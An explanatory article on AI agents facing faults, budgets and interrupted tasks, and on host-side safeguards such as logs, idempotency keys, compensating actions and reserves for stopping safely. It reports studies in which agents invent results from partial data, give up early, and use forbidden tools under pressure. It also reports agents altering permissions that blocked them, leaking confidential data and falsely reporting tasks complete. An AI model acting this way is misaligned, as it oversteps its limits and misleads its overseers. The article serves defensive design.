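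The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. Agents gave a false result in 38.3% of runs with partial data, 14.7% with timeouts, and 15.3% when the system denied them permission. To confirm that the content of the reply caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same calls fail in three ways. Partial data led to false results in 35.2% of runs, an empty reply in 19.8%, and an explicit statement that the data was unavailable in 16.0%. Tools should therefore return an error when they can't return all the data.

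Instructions help only with faults the agent can see. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values, false results fell from 15% to 6% after a permission error but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. Kraishan likewise found that asking two Claude models to check every result made no clear difference. A short warning did improve detection in a 2024 experiment by Sun and colleagues, but those models judged a single output and didn't have a longer task to continue.

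Letting the model reason in writing helped more. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, false results rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Reasoning models did poorly in Kraishan's study, but the two results are compatible because Kraishan compared separately trained versions and didn't remove the reasoning step from a model.

The host can also check the answer. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that tests whether the figures in an answer appear in the tool results or follow from them. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervised the steps after an error. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped much less with partial data, where false results fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total based on half the rows does follow from the rows the agent received. To catch that mistake,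 the host would have to check that the data is complete, for example by separately querying the database for the expected number of rows.

### When giving up is the right answer

An agent that reports failure may have done the right thing. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for fault tests, separates tasks the agent can still solve with the original tool, tasks that require a different one, and tasks the faults have made impossible, where the agent should stop and refer the problem to someone. *When Tools Fail* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary faults, which a retry can fix, from permanent ones, which require another approach or an orderly stop.

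Two runs with the same fault and outcome may not be comparable. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the error in one run, while in another the agent never receives the information it needs to discover the error. For example, using a wrong total is the agent's failure if a later tool reply showed the right one, but mainly a failure of the tools if none did.

### Showing agents their remaining budget

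Information about a budget can improve results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave search agents a fixed allowance of web searches and page visits. After each tool result, a tracker showed the agent how much it had used and how much was left. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find online (the last column is the cost divided by the share of correct answers):

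| Allowance per tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches used | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

Without a tracker showing them their search budget, agents allowed 100 searches used only about 14. They stopped because they had found an answer that looked good enough or had got stuck. With the tracker, agents allowed 10 searches were about as accurate as agents allowed 100 without it, and cost 31% less. But they cost 31% more than agents allowed 10 searches without the tracker. Showing agents a budget can help them use it better, but it won't necessarily make them spend less.

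At an allowance of 100, the tracker improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three benchmarks. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The tracker also began with advice on how to search with more or less budget left, so the budget figures alone may not explain the whole effect. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2025.

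### Hurrying and giving up early

A model can also react badly to a limit, especially if it misjudges how close the limit is. Fortune (2025) reports that Cognition, an AI lab, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 make quicker decisions as it approached the end of its context, sometimes cutting corners or leaving tasks unfinished. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) says that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that Cognition's solution began with enabling a larger context.

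This behavior has become known as context anxiety, though the name describes what the model does and isn't evidence of a feeling. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested for it in six models with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. All the problems fit within the models' token limits. The researchers looked for failures in which the model gave up and claimed that the solution would be too long:

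| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's report, did this much less often than Sonnet 3.7. So the behavior varies between models from the same developer, and results on a puzzle may not apply to long coding tasks.

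Models that showed this behavior overestimated their token use by about 24%, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating leads models to give up. But they asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so the overestimates could also be rationalizations for having given up. Training on successful solutions without such statements reduced the behavior by more than half, which suggests developers can correct much of it.

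Newer models more often make the opposite mistake. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They recorded complete runs of four kinds of task, including coding and managing a warehouse, then replayed each run up to a given point and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible.

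On every kind of task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In successful coding runs, the true cost fell within GPT-5.2's predicted range 44% of the time and within Opus's only 30%, although Opus solved more tasks. In runs that failed, models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run.

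Even late warnings are useful. A rule that stopped runs when the model's output declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 30 of every 100 runs fail and each run costs $1, the rule would save between $8 and $19 per 100 runs and stop two to four tasks that would have succeeded. That is a good trade for routine research but not for urgent payments.

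### Long simulations and a robot with a low battery

Small misjudgments can add up when an agent runs a business for months. An early test of this was Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), created by Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated and real settings. The agent operates a simulated vending machine. Every step is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and in its Arena version several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026) covers vending at several sites and lists newer simulations of online stores and a supermarket. It warns that one can learn little from an agent's final profit about why it succeeded or failed.

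In a warehouse task from *BAGEN*, a more recent paper, agents managed stock for 24 simulated weeks with limited money, time and storage space. They also predicted a range for what they would still need. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges were right 50% of the time, Opus 4.7's 36%, and Sonnet 4.6's 17%.

Andon Labs also tested how well models control a small wheeled robot in an office. In Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues' *Butter-Bench* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of tasks such as finding and delivering a package of butter, while people operating the robot remotely completed 95%. Each model had only five attempts per task, and the scores don't describe current models because all those tested are from 2025.

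During early development, the robot's battery was running low and its charging dock stopped working. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept failing to dock it. After more than twenty attempts, the model was writing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

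Judging from the log, the host seems partly to blame. After the second failure, the model sensibly recommended that a person check the robot and the dock, but the host kept sending the instruction to dock for at least twenty more attempts. Ending the run after a few identical failures and calling someone would have prevented the episode.

The incident led Sharrock and colleagues to test models by making them believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offering a repair in exchange for confidential information on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without recognizing that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was. Each result comes from a single conversation, without a comparison to a fully charged robot, so the results don't show that the low battery influenced either model.

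### Scarcity and forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of pressure on a much larger scale, giving twelve models 979 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity. Each task included a permitted tool, a forbidden tool, and a warning about the harm the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so only the forbidden one could complete the task.

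The agent then received up to twelve messages that increased one of six kinds of pressure. Under time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Under resource pressure, the agent lost computing power and memory until it had only one tool call left. The other kinds included financial losses and threats to replace the agent.

On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% with it. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, but some models were much more susceptible than others:

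| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4. A company that tests an agent only while everything works could therefore badly misjudge how it will behave during an outage.

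The models understood the rules. When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the tool was forbidden. Still, giving the tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping the same warning raised its average use under pressure to 64.2%.

The test probably exaggerates the effect of pressure. A run could last up to 156 turns with all the pressure messages but only 12 without any, so models under pressure had many more chances to use the forbidden tool. The messages still seem to have had an effect, because some models made more than 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after receiving one. The setup was also unusually harsh, because an agent that declined to continue was sent a more urgent message anyway. None of the twelve models is current, so the percentages are more useful as a reason to test newer models under pressure than as an estimate of how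 newer models would behave.

### What to tell the agent

An agent should know about a limit if it can use the information to plan better:

| Information | Tell the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and calls left for the task | Yes | The agent's own estimates are unreliable |
| A tool that is down, and when to try again | Yes | Agents handle explicit errors better than hidden ones |
| A result that is incomplete | Yes | Agents often fail to notice |
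| The reserve for recovery or an orderly stop | No | The agent might plan to spend it |
| Threats to replace the agent | No | They add pressure but don't help with the task |

If a real deadline affects the plan, the host should state it plainly in the instructions and explain what to do if the agent can't meet it, such as leaving the remaining invoices to the finance department. If the agent reports that it can't continue, the host should end the run or bring in a person rather than repeat the same instruction.

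The timing of budget messages also matters. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the host reports usage after every 10% of the agent's budget and, at 90%, instructs the agent to finish. If the budget still runs out, the host submits the agent's latest output, which works for a written answer but not for a payment.

The host can't rely on the agent to respect a limit, even if the host explains it well. The agent may miscount, fail to see that the task is hopeless, or break a rule it can state correctly. Kaynar and colleagues also found that, when the test environment allowed it, some agents changed the permissions that were blocking them. The host should therefore enforce every limit itself, in software that the agent can't modify.

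## Stopping in the middle of a task

A limit that stops an agent partway through a task can leave things worse than before it started. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 1,000 customers to a new billing system. The agent takes them in groups of fifty, in three steps:

1. It opens an account for each customer on the new system and charges $40 for the coming month.
2. It marks the fifty customers as moved in the company's records. On the first of the month, the old system bills everyone without this mark.
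3. It emails the customers about the change.

The agent completes the first four groups. In the fifth, it uses its last tokens to request the thirtieth charge. The host sends the request and ends the run before the reply arrives. The payment service carries out the charge, so the new system has charged 230 customers, but only 200 of them have the mark.

### What can happen to the thirty customers

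If nobody follows up after the host kills the agent, the old system bills the thirty customers again on the first of the month, for a total of $1,200. If someone restarts the agent from the first customer, it charges 230 people a second time, for a total of $9,200. If the restarted agent skips the marked customers, it charges only the same thirty people again, for a total of $1,200.

Leaving the agent paused avoids a second charge for the moment, but the agent may still hold a lock that prevents other programs from changing the records it is working on. Support staff then can't correct an address, and the old system's billing run may have to wait. Locks cause delays even when every agent is working. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) reports that in tests, 64 agents sharing one global lock waited an average of 2.4 seconds per task. A paused agent could hold its lock all night. It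 may also keep a key that an intruder could use to charge customers' cards. Some customers may have canceled by the time the agent resumes, which would make its context out of date.

The host should therefore release the lock and withdraw the key when it pauses the agent. It has to be more careful with permissions that allow a single action, because if it returns the permission for the thirtieth charge as unused, the agent can charge that customer again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, therefore requires the host to find out what happened to an action before it returns the permission.

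An ordinary programming error can cause the same trouble. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps, such as a shop. They looked at cases where a program failed after making some of its changes and the agent carried on. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent then did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated the rate at about 25%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 34%. In 20 of the 30 harmful cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four it deleted existing data, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

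Almost all the confirmed cases involved shopping, and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for more than half of them. The rate could be quite different for payments or for stronger models. Some of the wrong orders may have been mistakes the agent would have made even without the failure.

### A log written before each action

The company can't easily repair the damage because it has no record of the thirty charges. The host can keep a record by writing a log entry before it sends each charge and updating the entry when the reply arrives. If it logged the charge only afterward, a crash in between would leave no record.

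After a restart, the host can use the log to decide what to do with each customer:

| Log entry | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | The host never sent a charge | Charge the customer |
| Prepared | The host got ready but didn't send the charge | Send it, or cancel the entry |
| In flight | The charge may or may not have gone through | Check with the payment service |
| Completed | The service confirmed the charge | Mark the customer as moved |

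In the example, the log would contain 29 completed charges and one in flight, with no entry for the other 20 customers. *Agent libOS* distinguishes similar cases and never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a crash as evidence that an action didn't happen.

The number of charges in flight when an agent crashes limits how many can be left uncertain. According to *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), if a crash interrupts k calls and an operator allows the agent to repeat them all, there can be at most k duplicates. An agent that charges one customer at a time therefore risks one duplicate per crash, while one that sends twenty charges in parallel risks up to twenty. By default, the paper's design repeats no interrupted call until an operator has decided whether to allow it.

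Hosts often also save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's context and progress. The agent can resume from a checkpoint without the company paying for the earlier work again. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a host can always roll back an agent's context but can only partly roll back its effects on the world. If the agent charged thirty more customers after a checkpoint at the two-hundredth, the resumed agent won't have those charges in its context and will make them again. More frequent checkpoints reduce the number of repeated charges but can't rule them out, because a crash can always come between an action and the next checkpoint. The host should therefore compare the checkpoint with the log before the agent continues.

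### Checking before repeating

The log does not show whether the thirtieth charge went through. The usual rule for an action with an unknown outcome is to check before repeating it. Here the host would ask the payment service for the customer's recent charges and send the charge again only if it found none.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how well this works when the agent does the checking. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing and email, and Li made some of their requests go wrong. The instructions asked the agent to do everything exactly once. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in this share of runs:

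| What happened to the request | Duplicated |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted only after the agent had stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models nearly always checked after a timeout, which is enough when only the reply is missing but not when the request is still on its way. Suppose the thirtieth charge times out at 2:00. The request may have disappeared, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through at 2:10. A check at 2:05 finds no charge in either case. An agent that is certain to finish the task must eventually resend the charge if the first request disappeared. It will also resend the charge if the first request is delayed beyond that point, because the two cases look the same to it, and the customer will pay twice. Li uses this argument to prove that no policy based only on checking can avoid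 duplicates unless the delay has a known limit.

If there is such a limit and it's short, waiting works well. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a host that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

A check that can miss a delayed request may be worse than no check. When the strongest models in Li's study had no way to check whether an action had gone through, they duplicated it in 13% of the runs where the service had acted. When they could check but the service had no protection against repeats, they duplicated it in about 30%. Without a check, the models usually asked a simulated operator, who could see what had happened. Real operators are slower and sometimes wrong, so these results probably overstate the benefit of asking.

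### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the host attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. If the thirtieth charge has the key "migration, customer 230, first month", the host can safely send it again. If the delayed original then arrives, the service will not charge the customer again.

Payment services commonly accept such keys, but many other services don't. When Li made every simulated service accept them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

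The host should create the key itself and save it in the log. In a small trial of 17 recoveries, Trofimov and Novikov let gpt-oss-20b choose the keys, and the model gave an action a new key when repeating it. They found no reduction in harm.

They also considered deriving the key from the content of the request, so that two identical requests would count as one. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, because some tasks require the same request twice. For example, a customer with two subscriptions may owe two charges of $40. In the billing migration, the host can avoid the problem by making one key for each subscription on the list. This is harder when the agent chooses its steps as it goes.

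Keys prevent duplicate charges but don't repair the company's own records. If the service ignores a second charge to customer 230, the old system will still bill that customer until somebody adds the mark. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a host at chosen moments while it changed tickets and other records in a simulated service. A host with a log, keys and a check after each crash repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler hosts repeated 117. A host with keys but no log had no record of any of the 170 changes in one test. A host with a log and keys but no check couldn't resolve any of 100 crashes that came just after an action.

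With the full set of protections, the host completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest host. The slowdown should matter much less in practice, because Xu replayed recorded model responses, and a live model usually takes seconds to choose each action. Xu's design also keeps the host and the simulated service on one machine, and the tests covered only three kinds of simple record change, so the results may not apply to payments that involve several companies.

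The host shouldn't let its network software retry actions automatically. *HiveMind* retries failed calls to the model, which is harmless apart from the cost. When Li applied automatic retries to tools, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate action before the model could check. The company also shouldn't rely on the agent's final report, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Comparing the payment service's list of charges with the company's records would reveal the duplicate charges.

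### Undoing steps in reverse order

Sometimes the agent can't finish a task. Suppose it has opened the new account for customer 215 and charged the card, but can't mark the customer as moved in the records system because of a legal dispute. The company then needs compensating actions, which offset the effects of earlier ones. It should refund the charge before closing the account, because the payment service may not be able to refund a charge to a closed account.

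Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this method in *Sagas* (1987) for long database tasks that held resources and delayed shorter ones. A saga splits the long task into short transactions that finish separately. The database either completes all of them or runs compensating transactions to make up for the ones that finished.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to agents. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ, and if step Tⱼ fails, the host runs

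Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

In Chang and Geng's example, an agent has to book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a second hotel. If the second hotel is full, the host cancels the train, the first hotel and the flight, in that order. Chang and Geng tested models from early 2025 on planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a flight delay, but didn't measure how well this cancellation process works with real bookings.

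Undoing everything is often the wrong choice. The 29 customers with confirmed charges need only a mark in the company's records, which completes their move and takes less work than a refund. The host should treat each customer as a separate saga, so that one dispute doesn't cancel the other moves.

Engineers need to prepare compensating actions in advance, because an action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work at the same time, every tool has three parts. The first saves whatever is needed to undo the action, the second performs the action, and the third can reverse it if necessary. For instance, the tool saves a copy of a database before deleting it. If closing an old billing account erases a customer's discount, the migration tool should save the discount first.

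An agent that improvises an undo may delete too much. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. *POLAR* (2026) describes the STRATUS system, which reduces this risk by keeping a stack of the actions it has carried out for a separate undo agent to work from. Compensating actions can also time out, so they need log entries and keys as well. Without these, the company could refund the same customer twice.

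### Actions with no undo

A compensating action may leave some of the harm in place. A refund returns the $40, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. For some actions, there is little to compensate with:

| Action | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Sending an email | Send a correction |
| Disclosing a password or key | Replace it, and check whether anyone used it |
| Disclosing personal information | Warn the people affected |
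| Transferring money to an outside bank account | Ask the recipient to return it |
| Deleting data without a copy | Collect the data again, if possible |

The safest way to handle such actions is to hold them until everything they depend on has succeeded. Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, runs reversible actions such as hotel reservations immediately, because the agent needs the confirmation for its next step, and cancels them in reverse order if the task fails. It holds emails and other irreversible actions until the task succeeds. In the billing migration, it would hold each customer's email until the mark was in place.

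In a test of 500 tasks that failed before an email should have gone out, Atomix sent none of the emails. A host that relied on compensating actions sent 400, and one that resumed from checkpoints sent 200. When the researchers deliberately labeled the emails as reversible, Atomix sent 300, so the protection depends on someone classifying every tool correctly. Two older methods also sent no emails, but each needed more custom code per tool.

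Resuming from checkpoints looked much better in another of their tests, which used customer-service tasks with faults in 30% of tool calls. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), and the host with checkpoints completed 16 (53%). Six other methods completed at most 7%. A company that looked only at these completion rates would miss the difference in unwanted emails. The test used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models, and Atomix is still a prototype that runs on one machine.

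When a host releases actions it has held back, some may go through while others fail. If the mail server fails after sending twenty of fifty emails, the host can't recall those twenty. Atomix reports which actions went through and leaves the rest to an operator.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems for long-running agents, describes rollback as their rarest capability and reports that even fewer can undo effects on the outside world.

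### Why Ethereum can roll everything back

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, has a much cleaner rule for running out of resources. Every operation costs a fixed amount of "gas", and the sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for the gas the transaction uses. If the gas runs out, Ethereum reverses every change the transaction made and keeps the fee.

For example, a transaction that stores one new number uses about 21,000 gas to start and 22,100 for the write. With a limit of 50,000, it succeeds. With a limit of 30,000, it runs out at the write, and the sender pays for all 30,000 even though the number isn't stored. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal introduced an instruction that lets a program stop deliberately and keep its unused gas, though the sender still pays for the work already done. Bukov and Melnik (2021), in *EIP-3978*, objected that users pay for the discarded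 changes as if they had been kept, and proposed a partial refund.

If the billing migration ran entirely on Ethereum as one transaction, running out of gas would cancel all thirty charges and cost the company only the fee. Ethereum can do this because it controls all the data the transaction changes and makes nothing final until the transaction ends.

The real migration involves a payment service, the company's records, a mail provider and the customers' banks. The payment service cannot detect that the thirty charges belong to an unfinished task. By the time the agent stops, a customer may have seen the charge and canceled another payment to cover it, a decision that no software can reverse.

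A host can still apply Ethereum's rule to the part of the task that it controls. *Cordon* (2026), a system that stages an agent's changes before releasing them, rolled back failed work in a median of 4 milliseconds over 15 trials. The billing agent could list the charges and draft all its emails this way, and if the agent stopped, the company would lose only tokens. Once the host sends the first charge, it needs the log and keys.

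### Keeping enough to stop

A host can often avoid a bad stopping point by planning for the stop. Before each action, it should check that

B ≥ C + S

where B is the remaining budget, C is the most the action could cost, and S is the most it could then cost to reach a safe state. Which states count as safe depends on the task.

Pilots follow a similar rule. In the United States, a small plane flying by day in good visibility must carry enough fuel to reach its destination and fly for another 30 minutes, or 45 minutes at night. Many drones continually estimate how much battery power they need to fly home, and turn back when they get close to that level. The plane's extra 30 minutes are a fixed margin for surprises, while the drone's reserve grows with its distance from home. The billing agent needs a reserve that grows with each unmarked charge, because each one adds to the work it must do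 before it can stop, plus a fixed margin for a charge with an unknown outcome.

Suppose the agent started the fifth group with 60,000 tokens. Opening an account and charging the customer takes at most 2,000 tokens, and adding the mark takes 1,000. The agent also needs 3,000 to check one uncertain charge and 5,000 to write a report for the staff. After n charges, the total it could need is

2,000n + 1,000n + 8,000

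This stays within 60,000 as long as n is 17 or less. Other ways of stopping lead to different limits:

| How the agent would stop | Charges it can make |
|---|---|
| No reserve, so it stops when the tokens run out | 30 |
| It marks every charged customer | 17 |
| It refunds every charge and closes the account, at 2,000 tokens each | 13 |
| The host's own software adds the marks, using no tokens | 26 |

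Without a reserve of tokens for stopping, the agent charges 30 customers but doesn't finish moving any of them. A reserve lets it finish moving 17. Having ordinary software add the marks raises this to 26, so the company should do that if it can. Otherwise, the agent should add each mark right after the charge. It still moves 17 customers, but it never has to reserve more than 9,000 tokens, instead of up to 25,000, and a sudden crash would affect one customer instead of as many as 17.

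The reserve should come out of the total budget. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for time. If a run has a limit of W seconds and a reserve of r, the agent works for at most W − r and has r left to write a handover. The whole run, including the handover, stays within the limit that was approved. If the host granted extra time at the end instead, the actual limit would be higher than the one it announced.

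To choose the reserve, a company needs to measure how long its agents' turns take. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by agents from four providers. The median was 48 seconds, a quarter took longer than about 73 seconds, and the longest took 271 seconds. They round the 73-second figure up to 90 to set the normal working time per attempt. A reserve for an orderly stop should be closer to the longest time, because an agent that runs out of time while stopping could leave a customer charged but not marked as charged.

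The reserve must also cover checking the result. In one run described in *From Trace to Fix* (2026), eight checks and two repairs used up the entire budget before the agent could verify either repair. A search agent needs a much smaller reserve. The one in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) has to write its final answer when its remaining tokens fall below a threshold, and it leaves nothing half done because it has only been reading. The recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy* covers further attempts at a failed step, so the reserve for an orderly stop should be separate from it.

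A reserve helps only when the host can predict that the agent will reach a limit. A crash comes without warning, and an operator who orders an emergency halt may not want the agent to take another step. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately give the agent no time to wind down after such an order. Someone then has to use the log to finish or undo the work, so the log must be stored where both the operator and a new agent can read it.

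## What counts as a safe state

A token reserve lets an agent reach a safe state before it stops, but someone must first decide which states are safe. The billing agent is in a safe state when every customer it has charged is marked as charged. The safe state is less obvious for other tasks, where doing nothing is sometimes the most dangerous choice.

### Four ways to respond to a failure

People often confuse four engineering terms for what a system does when something fails.

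A fail-safe system goes to its least harmful state when it fails. On a train, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe breaks, the brakes come on automatically.

A system fails closed if it blocks an action when the check on that action isn't working, and fails open if it lets the action through. An electric door lock that stays locked during a power cut fails closed. This keeps thieves out but could trap people in a fire, so a lock can fail closed without being fail-safe.

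A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. Some automatic landing systems work this way, because a plane a few meters above the runway can't stop. If one computer fails, the others complete the landing.

A fail-fast system stops and reports a problem as soon as it detects one, instead of continuing with data that may be wrong. For example, a server can test its database password at startup and exit if the password is wrong, so engineers find the mistake before customers do. Fail-fast parts can also make a larger system fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a part fails. If one landing computer shuts down at the first sign of a fault, the others can take over more easily.

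SAE International, whose standard defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A stopped car can still cause trouble, as Waymo's driverless cars did when they stalled in traffic. To reach the side of the road, a car needs brakes, steering and sensors that keep working for a while after the fault. An agent's token reserve similarly lets it reach a safe state before it stops.

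### When stopping does harm

Suppose a research assistant reads articles and drafts a report. The host can stop it at any moment, because the articles don't change and the draft stays where the host saved it. The user loses some time. Being stopped is safe for weeks unless the agent has started something that keeps running without it, like the rented servers in the DN42 case.

An agent that orders a hospital's supplies is different, because the hospital goes on using them after the agent stops. For each item, the time left to reorder is

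time left = stock / daily use − delivery time

| Item | Stock | Daily use | Delivery time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 240 boxes | 40 boxes | 2 days | 4 days |
| Intravenous fluid | 900 bags | 300 bags | 2 days | 1 day |
| A rarely used antidote | 5 doses | 0.1 doses | 10 days | 40 days |

If the hospital's ordering agent stops at 5 p.m. on Friday, someone has to order more fluid by 5 p.m. on Saturday. Nobody on the wards will notice a problem by then, because the shelves will still hold two days of fluid. It would be safer for ordinary software to repeat the previous week's routine orders while unusual orders wait for a person. The hospital might buy too many gloves, but it can use them later.

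Stopping can do harm within seconds when an agent is repairing a live network. Suppose the agent has to replace a faulty route between two offices and must delete the old one first. What it should do when it reaches a limit depends on how far it has got:

| Last step completed | What to do at a limit |
|---|---|
| Saved the old settings | Stop |
| Deleted the old route | Add the new route or restore the old one |
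| Added the new route | Test it, and restore the old one if the test fails |
| Tested the new route | Stop and report |

If the agent stops after the deletion, the offices lose contact, and engineers may be unable to reach the equipment remotely to fix it. Some routers protect against this by applying a change provisionally and returning to the old settings unless someone confirms the change within, for example, ten minutes. This works even if the agent has crashed.

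A trading agent that stops can expose its firm to losses that nobody can predict. Suppose it has bought $1 million of shares and stops before it can sell them. If the price typically moves by 2% a day, the firm could easily gain or lose $20,000 in a day or $40,000 in four days, because typical price movements grow with the square root of time. If selling immediately brings in 0.5% less, the firm loses $5,000. It might accept that loss if nobody could take over until the next day, but not if a trader could take over within minutes. The host should also cancel any open orders to buy more shares, because the exchange can still carry them out after the agent stops.

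### Four questions that decide

Whether an agent can stop safely depends on whether the action can be undone, how much harm a delay would cause, whether conditions will stay the same while it is stopped, and whether someone else can take over in time.

| Agent | Undo | Cost of delay | World stays still | Takeover in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | Nothing to undo | The user's time | Mostly | Yes |
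| Hospital supplies | Usually, by canceling an order | None at first, then shortages | No, stock falls steadily | Yes, if someone notices within a day |
| Network repair | Yes, with a copy of the old settings | An outage that starts immediately | No | Rarely |
| Share trading | Only at the new price | Unpredictable | No | Only if a trader is available |

Whether the environment changes while an agent is stopped also matters when the agent resumes. A research assistant can usually continue from its draft, but a trading agent would have old prices, so it should discard its plan and start again with current prices.

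The question about takeover can be written as a rule. Stopping is safe if

time to notice + time to reach someone + time for that person to act < time until serious harm

Suppose the hospital's alert reaches the on-call supply manager after ten minutes, the manager answers within two hours, and placing the orders takes another hour. That's a little over three hours, well within the 24 available. If the alert goes to an office mailbox that nobody opens until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours pass before anyone notices. The agent stops the same way in both cases, but only the first is safe. When the rule isn't met, the host has to act before it stops the agent, for example by restoring the old route.

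Companies more often assess the risk of letting an agent act. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how the software company Dayos did this for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of requests itself, including password resets, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

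These questions leave out the harm from not acting. A password reset belongs to the lowest risk group because a mistake is easy to correct, but a delay could be serious if it keeps a nurse from opening a patient's records. A company should therefore give each task separate scores for the harm from a wrong action and the harm from no action.

### When a check is unavailable

The host may depend on other software to approve an agent's actions, and that software can fail too. Suppose the retailer's refund agent needs approval from a permission service for every refund, and the service times out because it is overloaded. The host has to decide whether to let the refund go through without approval.

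The case for failing closed everywhere is strong. If refunds go through whenever the service that checks them is down, an attacker only has to overload that service. An agent stuck in a loop could cause the overload itself and escape the check when it is most needed. An agent taking four actions per second would also get 2,400 unchecked actions through in a ten-minute outage. People notice mistaken refusals sooner than mistaken approvals, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails, including when human supervisors are unreachable or the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

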